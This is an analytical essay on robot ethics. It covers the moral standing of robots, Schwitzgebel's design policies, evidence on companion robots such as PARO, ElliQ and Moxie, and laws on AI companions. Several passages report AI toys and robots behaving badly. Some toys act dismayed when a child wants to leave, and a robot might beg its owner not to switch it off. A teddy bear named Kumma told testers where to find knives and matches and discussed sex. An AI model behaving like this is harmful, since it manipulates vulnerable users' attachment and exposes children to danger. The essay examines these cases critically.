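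Leaving out suffering may also not be enough. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara has a human-like intelligence and range of emotion, would gladly die to make a disabled girl's life even slightly better, and ends the novel in a junkyard, serenely content. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody should design a person like this, however happy, because a person with proper self-respect would not always put other people's interests first. Bryson's argument about ownership also rules out Klara, since Klara is a person, but a maker who promised only to leave out pain and frustration could still build a robot like Klara.

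### Moral standing and relationships

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reject the idea that a robot's moral standing depends on its parts or abilities. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, Gunkel (2012) argues that the usual criterion, consciousness, has no agreed definition, and that nobody can prove that even another human has it. On this view, we decide whether to grant moral standing rather than discover it. In his later book *Robot Rights*, quoted in a review published by LSE, Gunkel writes that we meet any other entity "first and foremost" in its relationship to us.

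In *Who cares about robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2012) argues that we should study how people perceive and live with robots. An engineer may see a system of parts where a buyer sees a household slave or a sexual companion, and each view affects how people use the machine. Coeckelbergh does not think these views are equally good, but he argues that the engineer's view is one perspective among others and cannot explain why people experience some robots as more than machines.

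This approach is influential but far from standard. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, found 294 relevant works and classed 23 of them as mainly social-relational. Scholars most often proposed sentience and consciousness as criteria for moral consideration.

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson agrees that societies construct their moral systems, and notes that some already treat particular flags and books as moral patients. But Bryson criticizes Gunkel and Coeckelbergh for overlooking that people construct the robots too, and argues that when we decide what standing to give robots, we should also decide what kind of robot to build. A society could grant standing to a robot vacuum cleaner, but Bryson asks who would benefit.

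A more serious weakness of the relational view is that it may make a being's standing depend on its popularity. A charming robot without feelings could gain protection through its owner's affection, while a robot that suffered alone in a warehouse would have no relationships to protect it. Human slaves had moral standing even though people around them denied it. Gunkel's doubts about other minds are also less troubling for humans than for robots. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) point out in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that we can infer what other animals feel from shared evolution and similar nervous systems, but we have no such basis with computers.

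Pasandi and Pasandi still favour a relational approach because they think regulators cannot wait for a theory of consciousness. They propose that regulators assess the relationships an AI system creates, and they do not claim that any current system is conscious. But the harms they describe, such as users' grief when a company changed its chatbot's personality, happened to people. Those harms are a good reason to protect users, which regulators can do while treating the machine as a product.

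The most useful part of the relational view for the design rules is its claim that a robot's appearance and behaviour shape how people come to regard it. If relationships can create moral standing, a maker who gives a robot a face and a pleading voice helps to create obligations that Bryson says nobody should have to a product.

### Cruelty to lifelike machines

Immanuel Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals become harsher toward other people. The robot ethicist Kate Darling has suggested that the same could happen with lifelike robots. Someone who regularly ignores a machine's screams, knowing that it feels nothing, may find it easier to ignore a person's. If so, we would have a reason to treat some robots gently even though we owe them nothing.

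The best argument Bryson knows against a purely human-centred approach to robots is that cruelty to lifelike machines may coarsen people. Bryson's answer, based on the EPSRC principle on transparency, is that makers should then stop making machines so lifelike. People can still become fond of a robot that does not pose as a moral patient, as they do of characters in novels, while knowing what it is.

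A plain design would reduce the problem without ending it, because some viewers felt sorry even for the spider-like robot that lost its legs. It would also do nothing about the lifelike robots that people already own.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) acknowledge in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that it would take experiments to find out whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to humans and animals. A convincing study would have to follow people for months and compare how they treat humans and animals before and after mistreating robots. A positive result would support rules such as a ban on abusing robots in front of children, much as a town might ban the public burning of effigies, but it would not show that robots have moral standing.

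### Schwitzgebel's two policies

Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed two rules for designers in 2015, and Schwitzgebel has developed them since. The Design Policy of the Excluded Middle is to avoid creating AI systems whose moral standing is unclear. The Emotional Alignment Design Policy is to design systems so that ordinary users' emotional responses fit the systems' real moral standing.

The case for the Excluded Middle is that giving a system too few rights or too many is harmful. If we give too few to a system that deserves them, we may commit something like slavery without realising it, and if we give too many to one that does not, we sacrifice human interests for nothing. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, finds the risk of such mistakes especially troubling when some well-informed experts place a system's moral status far below that of humans and others place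 it close.

Schwitzgebel and Garza describe Bryson's position as a version of this policy. But the policy, as quoted in *AI systems must not confuse users*, also lets designers "go all the way" and create systems that clearly deserve moral consideration, which Bryson would not allow.

| A robot's feelings | Bryson | Excluded Middle | Emotional Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It clearly has none | Build it as a tool | Build it | It should not seem to have any |
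| Experts disagree | Do not build it | Do not build it | Its design should convey the doubt |
| It clearly has them | Do not build it | Permitted | People should be able to recognise them |

Emotional Alignment is needed because people respond to surface features. Schwitzgebel once watched ASIMO, a child-sized humanoid made by Honda, dance and kick footballs at Disneyland. Afterwards, he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, but might have enjoyed shooting a faulty laptop. The danger is that if ASIMO and a stranger both fell off a ship, a passenger might save ASIMO instead of the stranger because its cries that it was dying were so convincing.

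Schwitzgebel and Sebo call this mistake overshooting. The opposite mistake, undershooting, is to feel too little for something that matters. They imagine a company that keeps an AI with human-like feelings in a bland box. The AI longs to live, but it can only show its user the message "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". Few people would kill a pleading child to raise their salary from $100,000 to $110,000, but many might press Y, even if somebody had told them the box was a person.

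A label cannot fully correct either mistake, because people can believe it and still feel the same. Schwitzgebel and Sebo would probably still let adults buy clearly labelled products that break the policy, as they can buy cigars, but might forbid the sale of such products to children. They also make exceptions for fiction and role-play, as long as people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards.

Both policies require someone to judge a system's moral standing, which is easy for a floor cleaner but may be impossible for the systems that matter most. If experts cannot agree on whether a system's standing is unclear, the Excluded Middle gives no definite answer. Emotional Alignment can still offer some guidance. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that a system of doubtful standing should express uncertainty when users ask about its standing, and that it should have fewer features such as a face and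 a voice if it is less likely to matter morally.

### Two robots and the rule on appearance

A company could build a laundry-folding robot that has no feelings but has large eyes that droop when its owner reaches for the off switch. Emotional Alignment rules out the eyes because they evoke pity for something that cannot suffer. A rule requiring robots to look like machines would also rule them out. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that the EPSRC principle on transparency already expresses the half of their policy that forbids such designs.

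Suppose experts in some later decade agree that a certain gardening robot feels pain in the cold. Its maker puts it in a plain green box with a small screen that shows the temperature. This design complies with a rule requiring machine-like appearance but violates Emotional Alignment, because an owner who saw only "−4 °C" on a frosty night might leave the robot outside to save a walk to the shed. The maker would have to give the robot some way of showing pain that people could not easily overlook.

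The gardening robot still need not look human. If it experienced cold differently from us, a crying child's face would mislead its owner about what it needed. For systems that may have moral standing, Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest combining familiar features, such as a face and a voice, with strange ones, such as a shifting, shapeless form. People would then feel concern without assuming that the system had a human mind.

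Bryson would not build the gardening robot. For makers who follow Bryson's advice successfully, Emotional Alignment and the rule on appearance never conflict, because all their robots, like the one that folds laundry, have no feelings. The conflict arises if a maker ignores the advice or creates a robot with feelings by accident.

In the second case, a plain design could make the mistake harder to discover. A robot housed in a cabinet and told never to claim feelings would behave the same whether or not it had any. Owners are badly placed to judge this anyway, because a robot without feelings can whimper just as convincingly as one with them. Researchers would have to look for evidence in the robot's inner workings, and makers would have to give them access. A ban on emotional displays should therefore apply to the robots that companies sell, but leave researchers free to study how the same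 software behaves without the instruction never to claim feelings.

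## Robots as companions: benefits, dependence and regulation

Companion robots are built to give company, comfort or emotional support, which they may do without feeling anything. They are a difficult case for a rule that robots should only be tools, because people can own one like any other appliance, but it works only if they become at least a little fond of it. Boden and colleagues wanted robots to be transparent tools, yet they welcomed robot toys as company for people who cannot keep a pet.

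### Company for people who have little

Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in New Hampshire, have outlived their second service dog. According to the Associated Press article *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), they now have Robbie, a robot that rolls into their living room several times a day and asks, for example, whether they want to exercise.

The best argument for companion robots is that many lonely people would otherwise have only the television, not the friend that critics tend to use as the comparison. A ban would take a comfort away from them now to protect relationships that some of them no longer have. Adults may also spend their evenings as they like, and nobody treats viewers' attachment to soap opera characters as a reason to ban soap operas.

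A plain machine may not work as a companion. Navon cites Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, who point out that removing a companion's human-like features undermines its purpose, because it has to win the trust of a child, a disabled patient or an older person. Manufacturers are acting on the same idea. In May 2026 Colin Angle, a former head of iRobot, unveiled the prototype of a furry robot called a Familiar. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) describes it as a companion whose personality develops as its relationship with the owner deepens. Such development would break the ban on self-upgrading unless the maker had tested the full range of personalities the robot could develop.

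All this assumes that companion robots do comfort people, and that something simpler would not comfort them just as well.

### PARO in dementia care

PARO is a Japanese robot modeled on a baby harp seal, and it weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and responds to touch and sound. Researchers have studied it more than any other companion robot for people with dementia.

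The most informative trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In ten others, residents had the same sessions with a PARO whose robotic features were switched off, which made it a plush toy. The other nine homes continued their usual care. Researchers who did not know about the other groups coded videos of the residents. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, a public body, paid for the trial.

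Residents looked at the working PARO considerably more than at the toy, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations, and talked to it somewhat more (0.29). Mood and agitation did not differ significantly between robot and toy. Compared with usual care, PARO produced slightly more pleasure (0.20) and slightly less agitation in video recordings (0.12), but care staff's questionnaire responses showed no effect on agitation.

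The direct comparison between PARO and the toy found no clear difference, so there is no clear evidence that the robotics mattered, even though the toy did not significantly improve pleasure or agitation compared with usual care. Residents with PARO also showed slightly more anger than those with usual care in the first and fifth weeks, although the difference was no longer significant by the tenth.

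This trial gives care homes little reason to pay for a robot instead of an ordinary soft toy if the aim is to make residents calmer or happier. The robot is better at getting a withdrawn person to look at something and talk.

A smaller Japanese trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (2026), compared using PARO once and three times a week for a month among 85 people with dementia in six group homes. Caregiver burden fell significantly more in the homes with three weekly sessions, but residents' symptoms did not. Every group used the robot, so the trial cannot show that PARO is better than having no robot. *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same trial. Takanori Shibata, who co-wrote it, works at the Japanese institute that developed PARO.

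Reviews that combine many trials are no more encouraging. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) covers 34 reports of randomised studies with 2,476 participants, from older people with dementia to autistic children. Of seven outcomes, which included depression, agitation and quality of life, only one improved significantly, a group of psychiatric and behavioural symptoms such as anxiety and agitation. The average benefit was 0.44 standard deviations across six studies, but leaving out any one of five of those studies made the result non-significant. Kim and Jeon estimated that the effect in a new care home could range from a moderate worsening (−0.42) to a very large benefit (1.30). They conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use, and that robots should add to human care rather than replace it.

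Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because residents can tell whether a robotic seal is moving. But researchers could choose better comparisons. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025), an overview of 16 systematic reviews, reports that robots were consistently compared with usual care. Such studies cannot separate the robot's effect from the effect of having something new and soft to hold.

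### ElliQ and other robots for lonely people

Besides people with dementia in care homes, possible users include older people who live alone and are mentally well, such as the man with the care robot. For them, the main aim is to relieve loneliness. Kim and Jeon did not include loneliness among their seven outcomes, and only two of their 34 studies took place in people's homes or communities.

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is the best-known robot for this group. It looks like a table lamp beside a touch screen, and its upper part swivels towards the user and lights up when it talks. It starts conversations, suggests games and exercises, and reminds people to take their medicines. Public agencies have given it to older people for free, and Intuition Robotics (2026) announced in July that Washington State now reimburses it statewide.

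The evidence for ElliQ is much weaker than its success suggests. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had used the robot for at least 30 days. Of the 173 who answered, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot there, and 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better. The survey had no comparison group, and the 105 people who did not answer had used the robot on fewer days. Some co-authors worked for the manufacturer, including its chief executive, Dor Skuler.

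ElliQ also presented the survey, and people who have grown fond of a robot may not like to tell it that it has made no difference. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may be biased and call for randomised trials. According to the trial registry MedPath, Baycrest, a Canadian centre for the care of older people, has already completed one, with a waiting list as the comparison. PlainTrial lists a target of 54 participants. No results appear to be public.

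The most quoted figure about ElliQ has changed as it has been repeated. In Fortune (2023), the acting head of New York State's Office for the Aging reported that 95% of users had experienced a reduction in loneliness. Broadbent and colleagues turned this into "a 95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 people, and Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, repeats that version. The original claim would be true if 102 of 107 people each felt slightly less lonely, but total loneliness might then have fallen by only a few per cent, not 95%.

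The best controlled evidence comes from a Japanese trial by Murayama and Takase, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. They recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. A random half had a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, and the others received nothing until afterwards. On a scale from 20 to 80, average loneliness fell from 41.2 to 37.4 in the robot group and from 39.3 to 38.9 in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 3.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9. This benefit was modest, less than half the 7-point difference that Murayama and Takase considered meaningful and had planned the trial around.

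Trained people listened to each voice message sent to BOCCO emo, at any hour, and wrote a reply for the robot to speak. This may help explain why one participant said that talking to it was like talking to a person. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. The trial is therefore as much evidence about regular messages from kind strangers as about robots. Murayama and Takase expect the result to apply to fully automatic robots, because users of those describe similar experiences, but their trial could not test this.

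The security company SECOM paid for the trial and helped provide the service, and its staff handed out the questionnaires. SECOM had no role in designing the study or analysing the results. Because the comparison group received no service, part of the benefit may have come simply from getting some attention.

Other recent results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those with an AI care robot improved on loneliness, isolation and depression compared with those without one. It also covers a study of the Hyodol robot in which reductions in loneliness were not statistically significant. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (2026) found only four studies of robots. Most were favourable, but one of the four was a case study and another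 relied on interviews.

Some ElliQ users were annoyed when the robot started conversations, and *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (2024) cites studies in which older people found such behaviour intrusive or patronising. A robot that waits for its owner to speak would avoid this, but it might do less for a person who no longer starts conversations.

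### Kate Darling's comparison with animals

There may be other ways to think of a robot than as a tool or a person. In *The New Breed*, Darling (2022) proposes that people think of robots as they think of animals, which they have used for work, war and company for thousands of years. Oxen ploughed fields and pigeons carried messages. They did not imitate humans, but did things that people could not do alone. People treated most animals as tools or products but befriended some of them.

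Darling's main complaint is that comparing robots with humans makes replacement seem inevitable. If people think of a robot as more like a dog than a substitute nurse, they can ask what it might add to a nurse's work instead of only when it will take her job. Comparing robots with animals also makes affection for robots look less alarming, since few people worry that pet owners will forget what a human being is.

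Some evidence suggests that robots can take an animal's place. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (2021) summarises a New Zealand trial in which residents of a care facility touched and talked to PARO more than to the resident dog. The groups were small, and a dog can walk away, so this is weak evidence that residents preferred the robot. It does suggest that a robot pet is a reasonable option where nobody can look after a real one.

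Darling accepts that animals are alive and can feel, whereas a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender does. On moral standing, the third option is therefore the same as the tool view. Darling and Bryson disagree about how people should relate to robots and how much to worry when people become attached to them.

The comparison with a dog fails most clearly over who controls the companion. A robot's manufacturer can change its character overnight with an update, or make it affectionate only while its owner pays a subscription. The robot can also transmit what it hears. Darling recognises part of this problem and names emotional coercion among the real issues people will face living with robots.

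The comparison between robots and animals is also weak on responsibility. When a dog bites someone, the law usually holds the owner responsible, since the owner chose, trained and controlled it. A robot's manufacturer has far more influence over its behaviour than a breeder has over a dog's. Treating robots as animals could therefore shift blame from manufacturers to customers, which the EPSRC principles are meant to prevent.

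Darling's comparison of robots to animals is also weaker for robots that talk. A dog that whines at the door wants to go out, but a robot can say "I missed you" without having a mind that could miss anyone. The comparison works well for PARO, a robotic seal that doesn't speak, and rather badly for ElliQ, which holds conversations.

### Does comfort require deception?

Many philosophers object that a robot's company is a sham. Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues describe two versions of this objection in *Social Robots and Society* (2023). Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argue that a relationship can be meaningful only if both sides can feel affection and concern for each other. Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that a robot only appears to give something back, so that people will accept it, and that the relationship therefore rests on deception.

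Some roboticists told Bryson that this deception is necessary because a robot cannot relieve loneliness unless people believe that it cares. Bryson answers that this claim needs to be tested by experiment. Someone would first have to show that robots cannot engage people's emotions without deceiving them, which seems unlikely because people care so much about fictional characters and about objects that plainly cannot think. If someone did show this, society could then weigh the benefits of deception against its drawbacks.

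Tony Prescott, whom Navon quotes, similarly argues that a person can have an authentic emotional response to a robot without believing that its mental states are like their own. Most of the people who felt sorry for robots in the laboratory knew that the machines felt nothing, which supports his view.

Attachment to a companion robot is similar to attachment to a fictional character, but the comparison is incomplete. A reader who weeps over a character in a novel knows that the character is invented, and the book ends. A robot's owner may find it harder to keep in mind that the robot's character is invented, because the robot talks to them every day, uses their name and remembers earlier conversations. Readers also have to do little for a fictional character, whereas a robot can ask its owner for something in return.

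Dementia is the hardest case. The residents in Moyle's trial scored about 7 out of 30 on average in a test of memory and thinking, so many may not have understood an explanation of what PARO was. Some may have taken the seal for a live animal. A label would not help them, and repeatedly correcting them would be unkind. But the switched-off seal was about as good for their mood as the moving one, which suggests that a maker need not simulate a living creature to give this kind of comfort. A resident might also believe that a plush toy is alive, but its designer would have done much less to cause the mistake.

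Participants told the researchers that BOCCO emo's replies felt authentic because people, not AI, had written them. Their comfort rested at least partly on the true belief that someone had listened and answered. Having people write the replies is an honest but expensive way to build a companion robot.

None of these trials tested deception directly. A suitable experiment would give the same robot to two groups of lonely people for several months. One group's robot would say that it had missed its owner. The other group's would be equally attentive but claim no feelings, and might say, "It's been two days since we played cards. Shall we play?" If both groups became equally less lonely, makers would have no good reason to let robots claim feelings. If the first group did much better, Bryson's second question would arise, and a competent adult who knew the facts could reasonably choose the pretence.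 Until somebody runs the experiment, makers should start with the honest version, because it is easy to provide and may work just as well.

### Robots in place of visitors and carers

Even an honest robot could do harm if it gave relatives or managers an excuse to reduce human contact. A daughter who knows that her father has someone to talk to may ring less often. A care home could buy robots and not replace a member of staff who leaves.

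The evidence on this is thin but mildly reassuring. In the Japanese trial, people with the robot had contact with others about 37 times a month both before and after the trial, and the comparison group's contact did not change either. Of the ElliQ users who answered the survey, 56% agreed that it had helped them connect with other people. However, the trial's four weeks were too short for a family's habits to change, and the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without ElliQ.

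The danger is greater in institutions, where managers may want to save money. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* (2023) examines the claim that care devices both benefit residents and make care more efficient. These aims can conflict. Most trials add a robot to normal care, so even a positive result would not show that residents are as well off when a robot replaces an hour with a nurse. In practice, robots often need people to help with their use. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (2025) describes sessions in Canadian care homes that families, students and staff all helped with.

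A public agency that pays for companion robots could require that human visits and staffing do not fall as a result. It could also ask for a trial in which some homes replace part of a carer's time with a robot, with strict rules for stopping if residents suffer. Without such a trial, claims that robots can relieve a shortage of carers are mostly guesses.

### The closure of Moxie

An owner who becomes attached to a robot depends on the company that runs it. Moxie, a small, round-faced robot that cost $799, talked with children aged about five to ten about their feelings and helped them practise social skills. Some parents bought it for autistic children. It used language models in remote data centres to converse.

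In early December 2024 Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, told customers that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Without the company's servers, Moxie would no longer hold conversations or do most of what families had bought it for. Embodied said this would probably happen soon but could not give a date, and it could not offer general refunds. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children. Some parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye.

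Later that month, Embodied announced that former members of its technical team were developing OpenMoxie, free software that would let owners run a replacement for the company's server on a computer at home. To use it, families had to install an update on the robot while Embodied's servers were still working. They also needed some technical skill and an account with OpenAI, whose models would generate the robot's replies.

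The rescue shows that Moxie could run without its maker's servers, although it still needed a language model. Embodied could have prepared the home version before it ran out of money. A rule could require makers of companion robots to prepare such a version in advance and leave the software with a third party, who would release it if the company failed. This would add some cost, but a companion robot can be harder to replace than a vacuum cleaner because a child may not accept another robot as the same friend.

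Embodied gained nothing from children's distress when Moxie shut down, so the closure was not exploitation. But a solvent company could exploit a child's attachment by raising its subscription to, say, $50 a month, because parents would have to choose between paying and telling the child that the robot would stop talking.

### AI toys in 2025 and 2026

Toys that talk through language models are now much cheaper than Moxie. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of several. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that used an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy suspended sales and OpenAI cut off the company's access. Kumma was back on sale within weeks, after what FoloToy described as a safety review.

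The testers also found that some toys acted dismayed when a child wanted to leave. This is a milder version of the plea that kept people from switching off Nao, aimed at a much younger audience. Better filters can stop a toy bear from talking about knives, but they won't stop it from acting sad when a child leaves, because its designers may see that as part of being good company.

In January 2026, *Wired* reported that two security researchers had been able to read about 50,000 conversations between children and Bondu, a talking soft toy, by logging in to a company website with an ordinary Google account. The company quickly fixed the flaw.

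The case for AI toys is weaker than the case for ElliQ. A lonely widow of 85 may have few other sources of company, but most small children have people to play with and are still learning how friendship works. They are also less able to remember that the toy has no feelings. A child who practises conversation with a robot under a therapist's guidance may be an exception. A toy for the general market could offer only stories and games, without claiming to be a friend.

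### Laws on companion systems

Lawmakers have mostly written their rules with chatbots in mind, but some of them cover robots too.

| Rules | In force since | Main duties | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | Reminders that the companion is not human; a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Included if they keep up a human-like relationship |
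| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Disclosure where users could be misled; a suicide procedure; extra protection for minors | Included if they converse and meet social needs |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Limits on dependence and manipulation; protection for minors and older people | Talking robots probably included |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2025 | No AI that distorts behaviour through age or disability and causes significant harm | Included |

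California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. This definition is not limited to chatbots on screens, and the law exempts smart speakers only if they do not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. A talking robot built for companionship would therefore normally fall under the law. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

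The law would not cover PARO, which has no language, or any other robot pet that communicates only through sounds and movement. It therefore leaves out some of the machines people grow most attached to. The EU's duty to disclose AI is broader in this respect, since the European Commission applies it to robotic pets.

In January 2026 Steve Padilla, the state senator behind California's law, proposed going further with a four-year ban on toys that contain companion chatbots. The ban would give researchers time to study the effects on children. But it would also stop the sale of carefully designed toys along with the bad ones, and families could still put a chatbot on a tablet.

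New York requires AI companions to remind users, adults as well as children, that they are not talking to a human. The reminder must appear at the start and at least every three hours of continued interaction. The rule covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. ElliQ, a robot the state gives to older residents, fits that description quite closely, so the state may have to enforce the rule on a robot it distributes.

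China's approach comes closest to addressing dependence directly. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for products and services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people, including by voice. The draft prohibited providers from making the replacement of social contact or the inducement of addiction a design goal, and from using emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. Providers would also have to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction, a requirement that a robot might break by begging its owner not to switch it off.

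The draft also covered two problems that the American laws do not address. It required providers to warn users before withdrawing a service, which would have helped Moxie's owners a little, although their robots would still have stopped working. It also barred providers from imitating an older user's relatives. This would stop a company from selling a widow a robot with her late husband's voice, even if she understood what it was and wanted it. Such a ban protects people who are confused, but it also limits the freedom of everyone else.

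Vague terms such as "emotional traps" give the regulator wide discretion, and Chinese rules on AI also control political content. Other countries could adopt the provisions on dependence without the rest. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people is narrower, because it applies only where the harm is significant. A toy that persuaded a child to make a $10 purchase would probably not break the ban.

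None of the American duties prevents a company from using affection to sell. A robot could remind its owner every three hours that it is a machine and still sound sad when the subscription is about to expire. A more useful rule would forbid companion robots from mentioning payment, renewal or cancellation, and have the company handle these by letter or email. An inspector could check this fairly easily by letting a subscription lapse and listening to what the robot says.
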